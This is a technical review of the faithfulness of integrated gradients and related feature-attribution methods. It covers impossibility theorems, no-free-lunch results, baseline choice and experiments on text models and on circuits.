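The reported share of 0% is weaker evidence against IG than it looks. With 100 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101. If the correction for multiple tests covers all 500 texts in a dataset, at least 50 texts have to reach that minimum before any of them counts as significant. The reported share can then only be 0% or at least 10%. IG could have beaten every random set on 49 texts and the share would still be 0%. The result rules out a strong effect on many individual texts, but not a modest average advantage.

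### Ten measures at once

Guo, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *DeepFaith*, ranked nine attribution methods on text by ten perturbation measures and averaged each method's ranks. The best possible average is 1, and a method ranked at random would average about 5. On film reviews, IG averaged 3.3 for an LSTM, second only to their own method, but 5.6 for a transformer. On news articles, it averaged 4.9 for an LSTM and 5.9 for a transformer.

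IG did better on the LSTM than on the transformer with both datasets, as in the planted-shortcut tests. But there was only one model of each kind per dataset, and IG again had a zero baseline, with 20 steps. The ten measures also all alter inputs and record the output, so averaging them doesn't remove a bias that they share. Guo and colleagues trained their own method to predict the effects of such alterations, so it is unsurprising that it ranked first.

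Occlusion and a method called Feature Ablation both blank out parts of the input and record the change, but their average ranks on news articles with the transformer were 2.7 and 8.5. This gap is another reason for caution about the ranks, since implementation details may matter as much as the choice of method.

### Reasoning on Llama and Qwen

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, tested IG itself on recent generative models, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen 3. A model that reasons in steps takes its own earlier sentences as input, and they were concerned that the usual approach ignores this because it scores the prompt for the final answer only.

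Suppose the final sentence draws 40% of its attribution from the third sentence of the prompt and 60% from an intermediate sentence that the model wrote. That intermediate sentence in turn draws equally on the first and second sentences of the prompt. The usual approach credits only the third sentence. Following the links back gives the three sentences 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. For longer chains, let $A$ be the table of direct influences, with negative scores set to zero and each row scaled to add up to 1. The total influence is then

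$$A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and each power of $A$ adds paths with one more link.

They ran IG with 20 steps and the end-of-text token as the baseline, and tested it on arithmetic word problems in two ways. For coverage, they inserted irrelevant sentences into each problem and counted how many relevant sentences got roughly an equal share of the attribution. For deletion, they replaced sentences with end-of-text tokens in order of score and tracked the probability of the original answer, where a lower probability is better. Each cell lists results for Llama 3B, Llama 8B, Qwen 4B and Qwen 8B.

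| Method | Coverage (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.551, 0.160, 0.382, 0.582 | 0.257, 0.429, 0.310, 0.204 |
| IG with the graph | 0.635, 0.151, 0.414, 0.580 | 0.229, 0.412, 0.297, 0.196 |
| Sentence replacement | 0.237, 0.262, 0.191, 0.230 | 0.289, 0.285, 0.238, 0.195 |
| Sentence replacement with the graph | 0.420, 0.437, 0.442, 0.425 | 0.213, 0.221, 0.184, 0.154 |

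Without the graph, IG had the best coverage among five methods on three of the four models. It usually ranked last or second-last on deletion, on this dataset and two others. The graph lowered IG's deletion scores in every case, though often only slightly.

Both tests may favour certain methods. In the coverage test, "roughly an equal share" means between half and one and a half times what each relevant sentence would get if they divided all the attribution equally. If a problem has three relevant and three irrelevant sentences, a method that gives every sentence the same score puts one sixth on each. That is exactly half of one third, so the method gets a perfect score without distinguishing relevant sentences from irrelevant ones. IG's high coverage could therefore come from spreading its scores evenly. The deletion test favours sentence replacement, which computes its scores by the same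 operation that the test uses.

IG did badly on both tests with Llama 8B, although it did reasonably well with the smaller Llama. Together with the trigger-word test by Lee and colleagues and the poor results in *Jacobian Scopes*, this gives little reason to trust IG's token scores on current generative models by default. None of these studies tried a wide range of baselines, so they don't show that IG can't work on such models.

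### Paths between two real texts

IG has a better record on generative models when it scores the connections inside the network. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* tested this on GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 such connections. Each task pairs a clean text with a corrupted one. After "The keys on the cabinet", the model should predict "are", and after "The key on the cabinet", "is". The score of the connection from part $u$ to part $v$ is

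$$(z'_u - z_u)\cdot\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial L\big(z' + \tfrac{k}{m}(z - z')\big)}{\partial z_v}$$

where $z_u$ and $z'_u$ are the signals that $u$ sends on the clean and corrupted texts, $z$ and $z'$ without subscripts are the two texts' embeddings, the derivative is taken at the input of $v$, and $L$ measures how far the model is from the clean answer. The experiments used only five steps.

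Here a circuit is faithful if the model still does the task when every connection outside the circuit carries the corrupted signal. If the whole model scores $b$ on clean texts and $b'$ on corrupted ones, and the circuit scores $c$, the circuit's faithfulness is $(c - b')/(b - b')$. For example, with $b = 0.8$, $b' = -0.6$ and $c = 0.6$, the faithfulness is 1.2/1.4, or about 0.86.

On the verb task, plain edge attribution patching, which uses a single gradient, found completely unfaithful circuits until it included 1,000 connections. The IG version avoided this and also did better at matching capitals to countries and naming the category a word belongs to. On a task about who receives an object, however, both versions levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6, while circuits found by replacing each signal in turn and measuring the effect scored above 0.8. On all six tasks, IG's scores correlated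 above 0.8 with those measured effects. IG ranked the few most important connections better than the single gradient did, though its estimates were not consistently more accurate.

Five steps may have been enough partly because the baseline was close to the input. The two texts differ in one word, so most of the input stays ordinary text along the whole path. The path also never shrinks the embeddings towards zero, so it avoids the failure caused by layer normalisation. And the difference between the two outputs is what the researcher wants to explain.

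This advantage doesn't carry over easily to heat-maps. If the baseline differs from the input only in "keys", every other word scores zero and completeness assigns the whole change in output to "keys", which the researcher knew before running IG. Inside the network, the signals differ in many places, so the researcher can still learn something from the IG scores there.

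## The impossibility theorem for complete and linear attributions

Completeness means that the scores from integrated gradients (IG) add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline. This helps researchers who want to explain that difference, as in the search for circuits. But people who read heat-maps often want to know something else, such as how the output would change if one feature were slightly higher. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) that IG can be no better than random guessing at answering such questions. Their proof relies on completeness and linearity, two of the properties that Sundararajan and colleagues had used to defend IG. It also covers SHAP, a family of methods that share these properties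 and average a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

### Three functions with the same score

Consider a model with a single input $x$, explained at $x = 1$ with a baseline of 0. There is only one feature, so by completeness it receives the whole change in output:

$$\mathrm{IG} = f(1) - f(0)$$

The score depends on the function's values at just two points. The table shows three functions that agree at both.

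| Function | IG at 1 | Gradient at 1 | Output at 1 | Output at 0.9 | Output at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| $\min(2x, 1)$ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $3x$ up to 0.5, then $2 - x$ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |

Lowering $x$ from 1 to 0.9 makes the output fall, stay the same or rise, depending on the function. The IG score is 1 in every case, so nobody could tell from it which would happen.

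The three functions each have a slope of $2 - s$ between 0 and 0.5 and a slope of $s$ between 0.5 and 1, with $s$ equal to 1, 0 and −1 respectively. IG averages the slope along the path. The average of $2 - s$ and $s$ is always 1, so the score would still be 1 if the slope at the input were 100 or −100.

The score can also change while the behaviour near the input stays the same. The function $x + 12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x)$ equals $x$ when $x \ge 0.5$, but its output at the baseline is 6. Its IG score is therefore 1 − 6 = −5, even though the output rises with $x$ near the input.

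More integration steps can't fix this, because these scores come from the exact integral. A different path can't either, since every path from 0 to 1 gives the same total. The scores instead correctly measure how much the output would fall if $x$ went all the way back to 0.

### Testing a hypothesis from the attributions

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reader of an attribution as someone testing a hypothesis about the model. Their poster gives two example questions. The first is how income affects a predicted probability of loan default, which matters to an applicant who wants to change the decision. The second is whether an image classifier relies on a watermark.

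Take the hypothesis that a slightly higher income would lower the predicted probability of default. The user sees the attributions $\Phi(f)$ for a model $f$ and answers yes or no. Let $h(\Phi(f))$ be the probability of answering yes. The rule $h$ can be anything, including a threshold on one score, a comparison between several scores or a coin toss. Then

$$\text{sensitivity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{yes}}} h(\Phi(f)), \qquad \text{specificity} = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{F}_{\text{no}}} \big(1 - h(\Phi(f))\big)$$

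where $\mathcal{F}_{\text{yes}}$ contains the models for which the hypothesis is true and $\mathcal{F}_{\text{no}}$ those for which it is false. The symbol inf means the lowest value over the class. Sensitivity is thus the chance of a correct yes on the least favourable model, and specificity is the chance of a correct no on the least favourable model. In medicine these words usually describe averages over patients, so the definitions here are much stricter.

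A perfect rule has a sensitivity and a specificity of 1. A user who ignores the attributions and says yes 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. Every guess of this kind gives two numbers that add up to 1. Theorem 3.3 states that no rule based on complete and linear attributions can do better:

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

The theorem has two assumptions. First, the hypothesis concerns the model's behaviour only in some region around the input, and the baseline lies at least partly outside this region. Second, the class of possible models includes models that behave the same way in the region but differently elsewhere. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces satisfy the second assumption, and Bilodeau and colleagues say that neural networks satisfy it easily.

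The obvious rule, to predict that the output rises with a feature if the feature's score is positive, can do worse than random guessing. For the function that climbs to 1.5 and then falls, it predicts a rise although the output is falling at the input, so its specificity is 0. Its sensitivity is also 0, because it predicts no rise for $x + 12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x)$ although the output is rising at the input.

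### How the proof works

It is enough to find two models with the same attributions $\phi$, one for which the hypothesis is true and one for which it is false. The user can't tell the models apart, so they answer yes with probability $h(\phi)$ for both. Sensitivity is then at most $h(\phi)$ and specificity at most $1 - h(\phi)$, so their sum is at most 1.

Theorem 3.4 gives the pair. The main idea is that changing a model away from the input can change the attributions without changing the model's behaviour near the input. For IG with a single baseline $x'$, the construction is as follows.

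1. Start with a model $f_{\text{yes}}$ for which the hypothesis is true and a model $f_{\text{no}}$ for which it is false. Their attributions will usually differ.
2. For each feature $j$, choose a function $g_j$ of that feature alone that is zero near the input value $x_j$ and equals some number $c_j$ at the baseline value $x'_j$.
3. Add these functions to $f_{\text{no}}$ to make a new model, $\tilde{f} = f_{\text{no}} + \sum_j g_j$.
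4. By linearity, the attributions of $\tilde{f}$ are those of $f_{\text{no}}$ plus those of the added functions. Only feature $j$ affects $g_j$, so by completeness it receives $g_j(x_j) - g_j(x'_j) = -c_j$, and the other features receive nothing.
5. Set each $c_j$ to the score of feature $j$ in $f_{\text{no}}$ minus its score in $f_{\text{yes}}$. The attributions of $\tilde{f}$ are then exactly those of $f_{\text{yes}}$.

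Near the input, $\tilde{f}$ equals $f_{\text{no}}$, so the hypothesis is still false for $\tilde{f}$. If a feature already has its baseline value, its IG score is zero in both models and needs no correction.

The added functions can be as simple as one ReLU unit per feature, like the $12\,\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x)$ in the earlier example. According to the poster, for every model that a test gets right, there is an equally simple one that it gets wrong. Showing the user the model's prediction next to the heat-map wouldn't help, because $f_{\text{no}}$ and $\tilde{f}$ give the same output on the input. If the hypothesis is only about changes, a further adjustment of the constant can make that output match that of $f_{\text{yes}}$ too.

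The theorem limits the conclusions that a user can safely draw from attributions that are both complete and linear. The two properties can coexist, and IG has both. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) misreports the result when it states that Bilodeau and colleagues proved "completeness and linearity cannot coexist".

### Why the plain gradient does better

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. For the three functions in the table, it gives 1, 0 and −1, which is what someone asking about the effect of a small change needs to know.

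Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient answers such questions correctly if the change is small enough. The reason comes from elementary calculus. If the slope of $f$ changes by at most $\beta$ for each unit of $x$, then

$$\big|f(x + \delta) - f(x) - \delta f'(x)\big| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\beta\delta^2$$

For small $\delta$, the term $\delta f'(x)$ is larger than the possible error on the right, so the gradient has the correct sign. This is guaranteed whenever $|\delta| < 2|f'(x)|/\beta$. For example, with a slope of 0.5 and $\beta = 10$, the guarantee covers changes smaller than 0.1.

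Beyond that distance the gradient may mislead. For the function that climbs and then falls, the gradient at 1 is −1, which correctly predicts that a small decrease in $x$ raises the output. But once $x$ drops below 1/3, the output is lower than it was at 1. The gradient therefore has the wrong sign for a user who wants to know the effect of setting $x$ to 0, while IG gives the correct difference in output.

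The user also needs to know how small the change to the input must be, and a heat-map doesn't give $\beta$. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) study this problem for tabular data by asking whether an explanation rules out any pattern of predictions on a random sample of other inputs. If a function's slope can change arbitrarily fast, the gradient at one input rules out nothing, because a tiny wiggle in the function around that input can set the gradient to any value without changing the predictions on the sample. If the slope can only change at a limited rate, the gradient carries information. This is compatible with the positive result of Bilodeau and colleagues, who let the size of the change to the input shrink to suit the model.

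### How often the sign is wrong

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* also includes an average-case result, because a worst case may be rare. For models drawn from a simple family of polynomials, the sign of a complete and linear attribution disagrees with the model's local behaviour at least a quarter of the time.

The theorem covers a baseline that is a distribution of values, with the attribution averaged over them, but excludes a single baseline of zero. The proof also drops a term containing the mean of the baseline values, so it holds only if that mean is zero.

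Quadratics show how such errors arise. Let $f(x) = ax + bx^2$, explained at $x = 1$, where the slope is $a + 2b$. Suppose the baseline is −2 or 2 with equal probability. The average output at the baseline is $4b$, so the attribution is

$$a + b - 4b = a - 3b.$$

For $f(x) = x + 2x^2$, the slope is 5 but the attribution is −5. Now let the coefficients $a$ and $b$ be independent draws from the same continuous distribution, symmetric around zero. They have the same sign half the time, and in at least half of those cases $b$ is larger in magnitude, which is enough to give the attribution the wrong sign. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. With normally distributed coefficients, it has the wrong sign 75% of the time.

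With a single baseline of zero, the attribution becomes $a + b$, which is closer to the slope of $a + 2b$. For the same normally distributed coefficients, the two have opposite signs only about 10% of the time. The average-case result shows that serious errors don't require a contrived model, but its figure of a quarter doesn't apply to IG with the zero-vector baseline that researchers often use on text, because the error rate depends on the baseline and on which models are likely.

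### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because training does not draw models at random from a family of polynomials. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. IG performed close to random guessing in almost all of the tests.

This makes it more likely that the theorem matters in practice. The proof adds functions chosen to deceive the user, but nobody designed these networks to have misleading attributions. The experiments also used ten networks per dataset, so the results are unlikely to come from one unlucky training run. Several of the text experiments with planted shortcuts are weaker in this respect.

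None of the networks processed text, however, and words, unlike incomes or pixels, can't change slightly. The experiments also measured how well attributions can be used to answer a particular kind of question, so a result near chance doesn't mean the scores were random. In the table of three functions, for example, IG gives the exact effect of a return to the baseline, even though it gives no information about the effect of a small change.

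The paper recommends first deciding what question about the model to answer. It proves that, once that question is set, running the model repeatedly on altered inputs can outperform IG and SHAP at answering it.

### The worst-case objection

One could object that the theorem's standard is too strict. The score depends on the least favourable model in a very large class, while a developer wants to know whether IG works on one trained model. By this definition, a smoke alarm that fails in one house in a million would have a sensitivity of 0.

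No letter or comment making this objection seems to have appeared in the journal, but it has a precise mathematical form. Suppose the developer knows that the model's gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. IG's score for feature $i$, divided by the feature's distance from the baseline, is the average of the partial derivative along the path. That average can't be far from the partial derivative at the input:

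$$\left|\frac{\mathrm{IG}_i(x)}{x_i - x'_i} - \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right| \le \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|x - x'\|$$

where $\|x - x'\|$ is the straight-line distance from the baseline to the input. In one dimension, with a distance of 1 and $\beta = 1$, an IG score of 0.8 means that the slope at the input lies between 0.3 and 1.3. The score then settles the question of whether the output rises. The theorem doesn't contradict this, because a limit on $\beta$ removes the sharply bending functions that the proof needs.

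Günther and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about other methods. SHAP, for instance, is uninformative in their sense when decision trees can have any depth, but informative when their depth is limited. They say their negative results don't make explanations useless, since an explanation can still be a good heuristic for debugging. They are concerned with high-risk uses, in which people expect to draw reliable conclusions about other inputs. They leave text and language models to future work.

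The inequality is less useful for text than for a model with a few inputs. A zero-vector baseline changes every token's embedding, so the distance between the input and the baseline grows with the length of the text. If the embeddings have similar norms, a passage of 100 tokens is ten times as far from the baseline as a single token, and the bound is ten times as loose. The developer would also have to know $\beta$ for the whole path, including the parts that don't resemble any text. A ReLU network has sharp corners, so it has no finite $\beta$ unless it is linear along the path.

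Training also does little to constrain the model's output at the baseline, because it fits the model to real inputs and no real text consists of zero vectors. The output there depends on how the model extrapolates. The model may well extrapolate smoothly, in which case the scores will be sensible, but test accuracy can't confirm this because no test example comes near the baseline.

*Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2023) notes that the theorem assumes complex functions with many linear pieces, and shows that scores for single features can also fail on very simple polynomials. Calling the theorem's functions complex is fair for models with many inputs, since adding one simple ReLU per feature can divide the input space into an enormous number of pieces.

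They instead ask whether the sum of a set of features' scores predicts the output when only those features are present. The smallest polynomial of the type they study is $x_1x_2 + x_2x_3$. At (1, 1, 1), with zero standing for absence, IG gives scores of ½, 1 and ½. The scores of the first and last features add up to 1, but the true output with only those two present is 0. Over all eight possible sets, IG's errors add up to 4, the same total as giving every feature a score of 0. No choice of three scores can bring the total below 2.

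A total over all possible sets may not reflect what a user cares about. IG is exact for the complete set, for instance, but You et al. give that set no more weight than any other. Still, the example shows that restricting attention to simple models doesn't make additive scores reliable in general, though it does for some questions, such as the direction of a small change in a smooth model.

### Words do not change by small amounts

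Replacing "good" with "great" in a text, or deleting it, changes the embedding by more than a tiny amount. This seems at first to put text outside the theorem. It also weakens the case for using the plain gradient instead of IG, because the gradient's guarantee covers only small enough changes, and the nearest real word may lie well beyond that distance.

The proof's argument does not depend on small changes, though. It needs only a baseline outside the set of inputs in question. For text, that set could be every possible passage of real words. A zero vector is not the embedding of any of those words, so a model's output at that baseline can change while its output on every passage stays the same.

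A classifier that reads a single word could give "good" a logit of 2 and "bad" a logit of −2 for the positive class. If its output on the zero vector is 0, IG gives "good" a score of +2. A second classifier could give the same logits as the first on every input a user could type, but output 5 on the zero vector. IG then gives "good" a score of −3, as if the word counted against a positive label.

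The same construction works for longer texts. For each position, we add a function of that token's embedding that is zero for every word in the vocabulary and equals a chosen number at the zero vector. By completeness and linearity, this shifts the token's score by that number without changing the output on any real text. A sufficiently rich class of text models therefore contains pairs that behave identically on all text but have any two sets of IG scores we choose. This extends the earlier example of $x_1x_2$ and $x_1^2x_2$, which agree on every text but have different IG scores.

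A comparison between two words in the same position can still be valid. In both classifiers "good" scores 4 more than "bad", because the output on the zero vector cancels out. A heat-map doesn't show that comparison because it covers only one text.

Choosing a baseline that is part of the user's question closes this gap. Suppose the user wants to know what happens when a mask token replaces a word, and the baseline is a row of mask tokens. The output with one word masked is then part of the behaviour being explained, so nobody can alter it freely to change the scores. If the model simply adds up a contribution from each word, each IG score equals the effect of masking that word. The same is true in an additive model of any feature with only two possible values, present and absent, because one value is the baseline and there is no third value to account for.

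*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of methods that divide an output among features, describes one common version of SHAP as showing what happens when a feature takes its baseline value. That is a legitimate question, and a user who is asking it has no reason to object that the score fails to predict the effect of a small change.

When words interact, as in "not bad", a word's score may differ from the effect of masking that word alone, even with a well-chosen baseline. Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores. How that sum is divided among the words depends on how the model's output changes across the mixtures of words and masks along the path.

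The theorem also doesn't predict how well IG will do on planted shortcuts. In those tests, IG has to identify the tokens that determine the label in a particular trained model. It can succeed on one such model, like the LSTMs that Bastings and colleagues trained, even if it would produce misleading scores for other models in the class. The theorem therefore doesn't show that IG will fail on a given text classifier, but good results on other models don't guarantee that it will work on that one.

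## Why theory predicts dependence on the model and the question

The random-guessing theorem covers integrated gradients (IG) because IG is complete and linear. A method without those properties still wouldn't suit every purpose, because a short list of scores can't describe a complicated model everywhere. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju, 2022) makes this idea precise for methods including IG, plain gradients, occlusion and LIME.

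### Attributions as simple approximations

Han and colleagues treat an attribution as the weights of a simple model, usually linear, that imitates the complicated model on inputs near the one in question. Methods differ in which inputs count as near (the neighbourhood) and in how they measure the mismatch between the two models (the loss). The explanation is the simple model with the lowest average loss over the neighbourhood. Han and colleagues fit eight methods into this scheme, including these:

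- **Plain gradient** adds random noise to the input, compares the slopes of the two models, and lets the noise shrink to nothing.
- **IG** with a zero baseline multiplies the whole input by a random number between 0 and 1 and compares slopes.
- **Gradient × input** does the same with numbers very close to 1.
- **LIME and occlusion** switch features off and compare outputs.

For IG, the weights $w$ minimise

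$$\mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\,\big\|\,x \odot \nabla F(\alpha x) - w\,\big\|^2$$

where $\alpha$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The constant vector with the smallest average squared distance to a varying one is its mean, so $w$ is the input times the average gradient along the line. That is the IG formula.

### A function that IG fits and misfits

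Consider the function

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 3x_2 + 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 1) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - 1)$$

at the input (1.5, 1.5), where the output is 6. The slopes are 1 and 3 while both inputs are below 1, and 3 and 1 once both are above it. Two thirds of the line from (0, 0) lies in the first region, so IG averages the slopes to 5/3 and 7/3 and gives scores of 2.5 and 3.5. Gradient × input uses only the slopes at the end and gives 4.5 and 1.5.

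The table shows how badly each pair of scores fits three neighbourhoods. Lower is better, and only numbers in the same row are comparable.

| Neighbourhood and error | IG | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|
| Whole line from (0, 0), average squared error in slopes | 4 | 12 |
| End of the line next to the input, same error | 8 | 0 |
| Each input kept or set to 0, total squared error in outputs | 0 | 8 |

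IG's scores exactly match the effect of setting an input to zero. Removing $x_1$ lowers the output by 2.5, and removing $x_2$ lowers it by 3.5. But $x_2$, despite its higher score, is the wrong input to choose for raising the output slightly. Adding 0.1 to $x_2$ raises the output by 0.1, while adding 0.1 to $x_1$ raises it by 0.3.

The first row also shows a weakness in the framework. Han and colleagues require the loss to be zero when the two models agree throughout the neighbourhood. The function and IG's approximation both equal $6\alpha$ everywhere on the line, yet the loss is 4. IG breaks the requirement because it uses slopes in directions that leave the line. It is still the best fit by its own loss, but "approximation along the line" describes it slightly too generously.

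### The no-free-lunch theorem

Let $\mathcal{G}$ be the class of simple models and $\ell(f, g, x)$ the loss of $g$ at the input $x$. The distance from $f$ to the class is the worst error of the best simple model:

$$d(f, \mathcal{G}) = \min_{g \in \mathcal{G}}\;\max_{x}\;\ell(f, g, x)$$

Han and colleagues prove that, however well an explanation fits one neighbourhood of an input, its largest error on some other neighbourhood of the same input is at least $d(f, \mathcal{G})$. In the proof, this other neighbourhood is the line from the original input to the input on which the explanation does worst. The largest error on this line is therefore the explanation's worst error anywhere, which can't be smaller than that of the best simple model.

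The theorem shows only that a simplification is wrong somewhere, because the second neighbourhood can be as large as necessary. It doesn't rank methods, and it is trivial when $f$ itself belongs to the simple class, because the distance is then zero. In practice, it means that nobody can say which attribution method is best without first saying which changes to the input matter.

In an experiment by Han and colleagues, which methods did best also depended on the test. They used a trained network that predicts life expectancy from 20 facts about a country. For 100 test examples, they altered the features that each method ranked as least important, which should barely change the prediction if the ranking is good. When they set the features to zero, IG, gradient × input, occlusion and LIME did best. When they added random noise instead, plain gradients and a smoothed version of them did best.

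Han and colleagues did not study text, but they find none of the eight methods suitable for discrete inputs with more than two possible values, and each word in a text is one of thousands. IG avoids this problem by working on embeddings, but its neighbourhood then consists of mixtures of word and baseline vectors. A person reading a heat-map usually wants to know how the model treats other texts, and IG's line normally contains no text except the input.

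### Two properties that can't be combined

Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, found a conflict between completeness and a property they call weak dependence on the input. A ReLU network is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into regions and computes one linear function in each. Weak dependence requires the attribution scores to be the same throughout a region. Their version of completeness is broader than IG's, requiring only that some fixed rule can recover the output from the scores and the input.

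They prove that no attribution method has both properties for piecewise linear models in general. A linear function of $D$ inputs is defined by $D + 1$ numbers ($D$ weights and a constant), but a heat-map contains only $D$. This argument requires the scores to vary continuously with the weights and the constant. Otherwise, a method could encode two numbers in one score by interleaving their digits, though the resulting heat-map would be unreadable.

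IG satisfies completeness and therefore violates weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret's example matches the function above when both inputs are at most 1 or both exceed 1. IG gives the two inputs scores of 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), 4 and 4 at (2, 2), and 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The ranking reverses even though all three points lie in the region where the slopes are 3 and 1. Srinivas and Fleuret call this counter-intuitive, and it is for someone asking about small changes. But for the continuous version of the function, each score is the exact effect of setting that input to zero, and that effect changes from point to point.

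They remedy this by scoring the network's constants as well as its inputs, which supplies the missing number. For the saturated function $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, this method assigns the whole output to the first constant and nothing to $x$. The scores account for the full output, but they are little use to someone who wants to know which word mattered.

*Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) studies people who want a different decision, such as a rejected loan applicant. An attribution provides recourse if changing the input in the direction of the scores leads to a good enough result whenever the person can reach one. It is robust if similar inputs get similar scores, which the paper defines as continuity. The paper proves that for any reasonable measure of what the person wants, there is a continuous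 model for which no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust.

The function $x^2$ shows why. Suppose people can move by at most 1 and want to raise the output by at least 0.5. Anyone below −0.25 has to move left, anyone above 0.25 has to move right, and anyone in between can move either way. Scores that give the right direction must therefore be negative on the left and positive on the right. If they change continuously, they must be zero somewhere in the middle, where they give no direction even though both directions work.

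Their counterexample for IG uses $f(x) = e^{-x^2}$ with a baseline of 0, and supposes a person wants to lower the output. IG's score is $f(x) - 1$, which is negative everywhere except at 0. If the person starts at $x = 2$ and treats the negative score as advice to reduce $x$ by 1, the output rises from about 0.02 to 0.37. This failure depends on reading the raw score as a direction. Dividing the score by the signed distance from the baseline gives the average slope, and moving against that slope lowers the output for every input except $x = 0$, where the theorem's conflict remains.

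IG is continuous only for sufficiently smooth models, although Fokkema and colleagues describe it as always continuous. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$ with a zero baseline, IG gives scores of 1 and 0 at (1, 0.99), and 0 and 1 at (0.99, 1). Lundstrom and colleagues had already shown that networks with ReLU or maximum functions can make IG hypersensitive to small input changes like this, and that limiting how fast the gradient changes prevents it.

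Recourse and robustness can coexist in simpler models. If the acceptable inputs form a convex set, as they do for a linear classifier, an explanation can point to the nearest acceptable input, and this direction changes continuously with the input. The theorem also assumes that a person can change their input continuously, as with income. Text changes in discrete steps, so the proof doesn't directly cover someone rewording an application.

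### What the uniqueness theorems establish

The case for IG rests on uniqueness theorems, which prove that only one method has a given list of desirable properties. Sundararajan and colleagues originally argued that only path methods satisfy the basic axioms, and that only the straight-line path also respects symmetry. Both steps of the argument needed correction.

The first step fails for paths that double back. For $x_1 x_2$ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), the path (0, 0) → (0, 1) → (1, 1) → (1, 0) → (0, 0) → (0, 1) → (1, 1) gives $x_1$ a score of 2 and $x_2$ a score of −1. These add up to 1, as completeness requires, and the method satisfies the other basic axioms too. But $x_2$ gets a negative score even though increasing it from 0 to 1 never lowers the output here.

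The extra axiom of Lundstrom and colleagues rules out that negative score. For smooth models, the remaining methods are exactly those that average attributions over paths on which no feature reverses direction. These include IG and a version of SHAP that switches features from baseline to input one at a time and averages over every possible order.

The second step fails because the symmetry axiom applies only when two interchangeable features have equal input values and equal baseline values. Lerma and Lucas pointed out in 2021 that a path can satisfy the axiom by being straight in those cases, even if it bends in all others. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn fixed this by also requiring that scores stay the same when the units of a feature change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The path must then keep the same shape for every input, which leaves only the straight line.

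They also single out IG without assuming a single path, by adding one of these requirements to others:

- **Proportionality.** If the output depends only on the sum of the inputs, the scores are proportional to the inputs. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that this makes more sense for investors sharing a return than for features of a model.
- **Symmetric monotonicity.** If one feature's slope is never greater than another's between the baseline and the input, its score per unit of change isn't greater either.
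- **Sharing by exponents.** In a product of powers, each input gets credit in proportion to its exponent.

The last requirement suits text badly. For the function $x_1^{100}x_2$, with inputs measured from the baseline, IG gives the first input 100/101 of the credit and SHAP gives it half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider IG's division fairer. But when each input can only be present or absent, the exponent doesn't affect the output, so someone who explains a text model by which words are present has little reason to impose this requirement.

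The uniqueness theorems show that anyone who wants all the properties on one of these lists must use IG. They can't show that those properties make the scores answer a particular question about the model. They also take the baseline as given, so they don't help anyone choose between zero vectors and mask tokens. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn themselves think it unlikely that a single best attribution method exists. They point out that in cost-sharing, where the mathematics comes from, no method can satisfy every desirable property.

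### Two meanings of "task-dependent"

The experiments and the theorems both seem to show that faithfulness depends on the task, but "task" means something different in each. Madsen and colleagues concluded from Recursive ROAR that faithfulness is "both model-dependent and task-dependent", where a task is a dataset, such as film reviews. They asked the same question about every model, whether masking the highest-scored tokens hurts performance. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* and related work, the task is the end-task, the question a user wants to answer about a model.

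| Result | What stayed the same | What changed | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recursive ROAR | The question | Dataset and architecture | Dependence on dataset and model |
| Planted shortcuts | The question | Dataset, architecture and type of shortcut | Dependence on dataset and model |
| Life-expectancy tests | Model and dataset | Zeros or random noise | Dependence on the question |
| No-free-lunch theorem | Model and explanation | Neighbourhood | Dependence on the question |

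Either kind of dependence can occur without the other. In a model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, IG gives the exact effect of returning a feature to its baseline, whatever the dataset, but it can still be wrong about the effect of small changes, as in the worked example. A method could also fail on one dataset and succeed on another for the same question.

Experiments on text can also test dependence on the question. When Basu and Chakraborty swapped tokens instead of deleting them, the same scores for a Llama model went from clearly beating a random choice of tokens to doing worse than one. But those scores were attention weights, so the result doesn't measure how much IG would vary.

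The theorems only partly explain why results differ between datasets. Training on a different dataset produces a different function, and a mismatch between the line IG integrates along and the user's question may be harmless for one function and serious for another. It is therefore unsurprising that results vary, but the theorems don't predict that IG would do well on film reviews and badly on questions about short stories. Those results may also reflect differences in how well the test works on each dataset.

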